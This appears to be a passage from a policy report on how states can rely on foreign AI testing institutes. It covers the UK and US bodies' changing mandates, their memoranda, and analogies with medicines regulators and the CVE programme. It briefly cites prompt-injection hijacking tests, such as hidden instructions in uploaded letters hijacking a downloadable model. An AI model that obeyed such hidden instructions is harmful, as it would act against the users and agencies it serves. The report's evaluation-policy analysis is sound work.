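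Three months later, Kyle removed "safety" from the institute's name by ministerial announcement. In July 2025 an MP asked him whether he planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark answered on his behalf that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use. Her answer has little bearing on whether a testing body needs a legal basis, though the policy is sensible for a hospital's diagnostic software.

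Parliament has returned to the subject under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was exploring measures narrower than a ban to address national security risks. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, and pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor disclosure of incidents.

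The UK institute can have influence without a statute. The current prime minister, Andy Burnham, evidently listens to it, though nothing obliges the next one to. On 30 November he read MPs part of a letter from the institute, received the day before, warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. He said he would publish the letter that afternoon (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also called on other nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

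The US centre also lacks formal authorisation from Congress, as FedScoop pointed out. Several proposals in 2026 would provide it:

- Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill in February that would authorise the centre, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026).
- Congressman Ted Lieu included a section on the centre in the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) in April.
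- The draft "Great American AI Act" would authorise $100 million a year for three years. The Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).
- Congressman Jay Obernolte introduced a narrower bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026).

The House science committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AIP's page tracking the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists that vote as the latest step. The bill's text is detailed enough to compare with what happened to the centre.

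| Event in 2025 or 2026 | Would Obernolte's bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Secretary orders the centre to resist foreign regulation | Not clearly: this is not among the listed duties, but the list is open-ended |
| Two directors leave within three months | No: the secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term |
| The White House reportedly halts publication of model reviews | No: the director "may" publish evaluations, but need not |
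| The president gives security agencies the main role in a new testing process | No, though the director would have had a seat in the discussions |
| Officials begin reporting informally to the White House | No: the centre would belong to NIST by law, but its director could advise the White House directly |

The bill would still make an important improvement by legally requiring the director to evaluate frontier systems from both the US and its adversaries. The specific task Lutnick set, to look for backdoors and foreign influence, covers only adversaries' systems. The Commerce Secretary would also have to report the centre's goals and priorities to Congress every year, which could alert foreign readers to an unannounced change.

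Foreign institutes would be allowed to cooperate but would have no right to receive anything. The director "may share information" with similar bodies abroad, except in adversary countries. Developers' information would not be made public without their consent. American federal, state, local and tribal governments could not use it to regulate the developer, but this ban does not mention foreign governments. A company might therefore resist any sharing of its information with a foreign institute that works closely with a regulator.

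A statute would mainly give relying states time, because changing a law usually takes months of public argument, whereas Lutnick rewrote the centre's tasks in a single statement. But Congress can authorise money without providing it, and Obernolte's bill would expire after five years. Even a permanent law could not make ministers welcome inconvenient findings.

### What the UK and US promised each other

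The UK should be better placed than any other state to obtain firm promises from the US centre. The two governments signed a memorandum on AI safety in April 2024. They planned to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges and share information about AI's capabilities and risks. The institutes did much of this, including jointly testing two American models later that year. But the memorandum was a statement of intent, and when the governments announced it they did not promise to warn each other before changing an institute's mandate.

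The second agreement came during President Trump's state visit in September 2025, after both institutes had changed their names. The agreement, published by the White House as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. In it, the governments say they intend to advance the institutes' partnership by working towards best practice in measurement, improving their understanding of the most capable models and exchanging staff. They do not promise each other test results or access to models.

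The agreement creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money. Either government can end it by written notice, which takes effect on a date both agree or, failing that, after 180 days. The notice requirement covers only ending the agreement, so a government that gave its institute a new mandate, or told it to stop publishing, would not have to notify the other.

The 180-day wait gave the UK little protection, because the US could stop carrying out the agreement without ending it. The governments had agreed that the deal would take effect "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement. In December 2025 the US suspended the technology deal. British officials said the US had sought concessions in areas of trade outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025).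 Michael Kratsios of the White House said the UK had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the deal could resume, TRT World reported.

Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that talks restarted in February 2026 but that the revival was still only partial in late October. The governments still disagreed about online safety rules and the UK's 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Restrictions on American farm products had also contributed to the original breakdown, so disputes over food and tax had held up an agreement on measuring AI.

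The institutes kept working together even while the deal's future was unsettled, and published the Kimi K3 assessment in July 2026. In September, a White House request interrupted British access to new models until UK lobbying restored it. The memorandum seems to have affected cooperation less than shared technical interests, which sustained it, and political pressure, which interrupted it. A smaller state should probably not spend years negotiating a similar text.

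### How medicines regulators rely on one another

Medicines regulators have a more developed system of reliance. A small country's authority cannot repeat every clinical trial or inspect every factory, so it uses the work of larger authorities. The World Health Organization's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) makes the relying authority accountable for its own decision. To recognise another authority's decisions, it also needs evidence that the other authority's requirements are good enough for its own country.

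Suppose a small country wants to approve a vaccine that a European regulator has already assessed. Its authority would work roughly as follows:

1. It checks that the product is the same, down to its composition, strength and manufacturing process.
2. It obtains the European assessment report, since the bare approval does not explain the reasoning.
3. It looks for local differences that could change the answer, such as a hotter climate in which the vaccine might spoil.
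4. It makes its own decision and records the reasons.
5. It follows later changes to the product and new safety warnings.

Most of this also applies to AI. A language in which nobody has tested the safeguards is the equivalent of a hot climate. A ministry that followed these steps would not have assumed that a finding about one version of Mythos Preview applied to the next.

The comparison fails mainly because medicines regulators have powers that the AI institutes lack. A company that wants to sell a medicine has to submit its evidence, and the regulator has to reach a decision. Neither AI institute can demand an unreleased model or approve one for release. WHO also assesses medicines regulators and lists those that meet its standards, so a small country does not have to judge a foreign authority by itself, but nobody does this for AI institutes.

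Checking that a product is still the one that was tested is also harder for AI than for medicines. A factory can make the same tablet for twenty years, and a chemist can confirm that it hasn't changed. The operator of an online AI service can change the model, its instructions or its filters overnight without changing its name. An open-weight model is easier to check because a buyer can confirm that its files match the ones the testers used, although the software around them may still differ.

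### When the vulnerability catalogue nearly lost its funding

The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) in cybersecurity is a closer comparison in one respect, because it is a public service that the world uses and one American agency pays for. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a bank in Nairobi and a software company in California can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the programme under a contract with CISA, the US cyber agency.

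On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that the contract would expire the next day. At the last minute, CISA extended it for 11 months. The programme kept issuing numbers, but users had learned that a contracting problem in Washington could stop them with a day's warning.

Some users responded within days. Members of the programme's board announced a nonprofit foundation, which they had been working on for a year, to end the programme's dependence on a single government. In Luxembourg, the computer emergency centre CIRCL started a decentralised scheme that lets organisations issue numbers without waiting for a central office. The scheme kept the existing CVE numbers, so nobody had to relabel old records.

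The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, formally launched the European Vulnerability Database in May. An EU directive had required such a database since 2022, before the crisis. It lists flaws under its own identifiers, links them to CVE numbers and shows which ones attackers are already using. If the American programme stopped, the database could keep existing records available and give Europeans somewhere to register new flaws.

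It could not immediately replace the whole programme. Much of its information comes from CVE records, so its supply of new entries would shrink. More importantly, a shared number is useful because everyone uses it. If Europe, the US and China each gave the same flaw a different number, security teams would spend time matching the lists and would sometimes make mistakes.

American lawmakers have been slow to fix the underlying weakness, and users abroad would have been unwise to wait for them. Fourteen months after the scare, lawmakers were still planning to write CISA's role into law through an amendment to the 2027 defence bill, according to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

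AI test results are much harder to replace than the CVE catalogue. Anyone can copy the CVE records, which stay useful for as long as people run the affected software, and hundreds of organisations around the world already issue CVE numbers for flaws in their own products or fields. Copied AI test results soon go out of date as new models replace the ones tested, and few states can produce new results themselves.

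The CVE crisis also had a clear date, which forced people to act. But the US centre went on testing after the reported halt in publication and released two more reports, so a relying state could easily have missed the change.

### Terms a relying state could set

These cases suggest five protections. A state can keep records, choose what prompts a review and set expiry dates on its own. It needs the foreign institute's agreement to get advance notice and any methods or data that are not public. The cost estimates below are rough judgements.

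A relying state can keep **a record of which finding supports which decision**. The hypothetical government that wants an assistant for benefits and permits might keep an entry like this one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Let the assistant read letters that people upload |
| Foreign finding | None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 |
| Source | US centre, July 2026 |
| Version tested | The downloadable model, not Z.ai's online service |
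| Not covered | Attacks in the local language; attacks designed for our system |
| Our own evidence | A trial with 50 altered letters |
| Review if | The supplier changes the model, or somebody publishes a better attack |
| Expires | January 2027 |
| Until renewed | Staff read uploaded letters instead |

Such a record does not detect a change at a foreign institute, but an official can use it to check quickly whether the change matters. When Kyle excluded bias in February 2025, an official could have searched the record for decisions that relied on British bias research, and would probably have found none. In June 2026, a similar search would have shown which services depended on regular American updates.

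An entry might take an hour or two, not counting any local trial. The "not covered" line is the hard part, because whoever writes it has to understand the test well enough to see what is missing. A small state may have no such person, or may lose its only one to a company that pays better. It could share an expert with its neighbours, since the same foreign findings will appear in all their records.

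**Events that trigger a review.** A state could agree in advance to look again when:

- a government changes the testing body's instructions
- the body loses its head, or another office takes control of it
- the body stops publishing a type of result
- a government or company restricts access to a model
- a supplier replaces the model in use

The first four would have prompted at least eight reviews between February 2025 and September 2026: one each for the two changes of mandate, the two departures from the US centre, the disappearance of the tests for Chinese government narratives, the halt in publication, the export ban and the interruption of British access. Eight full reviews would be too many for a small ministry, but with a good record, most would be short. A director's departure, for example, would rarely affect results already published.

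This approach works only if the state learns of the change. The Commerce Secretary's reported invitation to two White House officials to help run the centre became public only six months later. A state can partly get round this by reviewing its reliance whenever four months pass without a new US model evaluation. That rule would have prompted a review in late November 2026, even if no journalist had heard about the halt. It would also have raised a false alarm in April 2026, shortly before the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation appeared. One unnecessary review is a small burden, but a state with no staff to watch foreign institutes may not notice the gap either.

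Advance notice would have been hard to give in 2025. In early March, ninety days before Lutnick's announcement, supporters of the US institute were still trying to save it, and its staff could not have warned foreign partners about a mandate that nobody had written yet. A more realistic clause would require notice within a week of a decision and ask the institute to keep running its old tests for six months if its government allows it.

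A clause promising notice of changes might have softened the loss of the narrative tests in 2026. It would have helped less with the halt in publication, because a White House that wanted the centre to be quiet is unlikely to have let it send a letter explaining why. A notice is easy to send, but governments avoid promising one because the promise restricts a minister's freedom. The UK did not obtain such a promise in its 2025 deal with the US, so a country with less to offer is unlikely to do better alone.

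The Network could ask each member to publish a short, dated statement of what it tests, which countries' models it covers and what it withholds, and to renew it every six months. Non-members could read it too. If a statement did not appear, readers would know something might be wrong, even if the institute could not tell them what. Another possible route is a global convention on AI safety and security. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is collecting evidence on this, with the UK's 2027 G20 presidency in mind.

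A small state may have more influence as a customer. It can ask the supplier for 30 days' notice before replacing a model, and for permission to test the new version first. With these terms, the state could catch the kind of update that made the first Mythos Preview findings out of date within a month, though not a change at a foreign institute. Large suppliers often insist on standard contracts, so several small states would do better to negotiate together.

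Open-source licences already give a state most of the rights it needs to keep using the tools they cover. It can keep its own copies of Inspect, the UK institute's testing framework, and of the US centre's additions to the AgentDojo hijacking tests. When the centre reportedly had to stop publishing, a state with these copies and capable engineers could have run hijacking tests on newer models itself. It could also have added attacks in its own language, which neither institute was likely to do.

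Private tests are more difficult, because the institutes have good reasons to keep them secret. One compromise is escrow, in which another trusted institute holds the tests and scoring instructions and may use them if the original body stops testing. Canada's institute, for example, could then continue a series without the US publishing the questions. The holder would need secure facilities, and the original body would have to keep the copy up to date. American agencies would also have to let classified material leave their control, and they may well refuse.

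Escrow would be most useful for Chinese open-weight models. It would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because a tester who holds the questions still needs access to the model. Small states could not normally hold the escrowed material themselves, but they could ask the holder to publish the results.

A relying state can give each finding an expiry date based on how quickly that kind of finding goes out of date. The UK institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.4-fold in six months, almost sixfold in a year and about 200-fold over a three-year contract, although the trend may not last. A finding that models cannot yet do something dangerous should therefore expire within about six months.

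A finding that a particular model version has a weakness can stay valid longer than a finding that it resists attack, because attackers keep looking for new methods. If hidden instructions hijack a downloaded model today, they will probably still hijack the same files next year unless somebody adds a defence.

Under a six-month limit, the US centre's September 2025 finding that a US model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best would have expired in March 2026, before the centre's next DeepSeek evaluation reversed it in May. The same limit would have been too slow for the Mythos Preview update, so a state needs certain events to trigger a review, as well as set dates.

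Expiry dates create more work than it may seem, because somebody has to find new evidence or repeat a test each time a finding expires. A small state can set the date by itself but may lack the evidence to renew the finding, especially if the foreign body has stopped publishing. It should therefore decide at the start what happens if no new evidence arrives. In the sample entry, staff would go back to reading the uploaded letters, while the assistant would continue to answer questions about opening hours.
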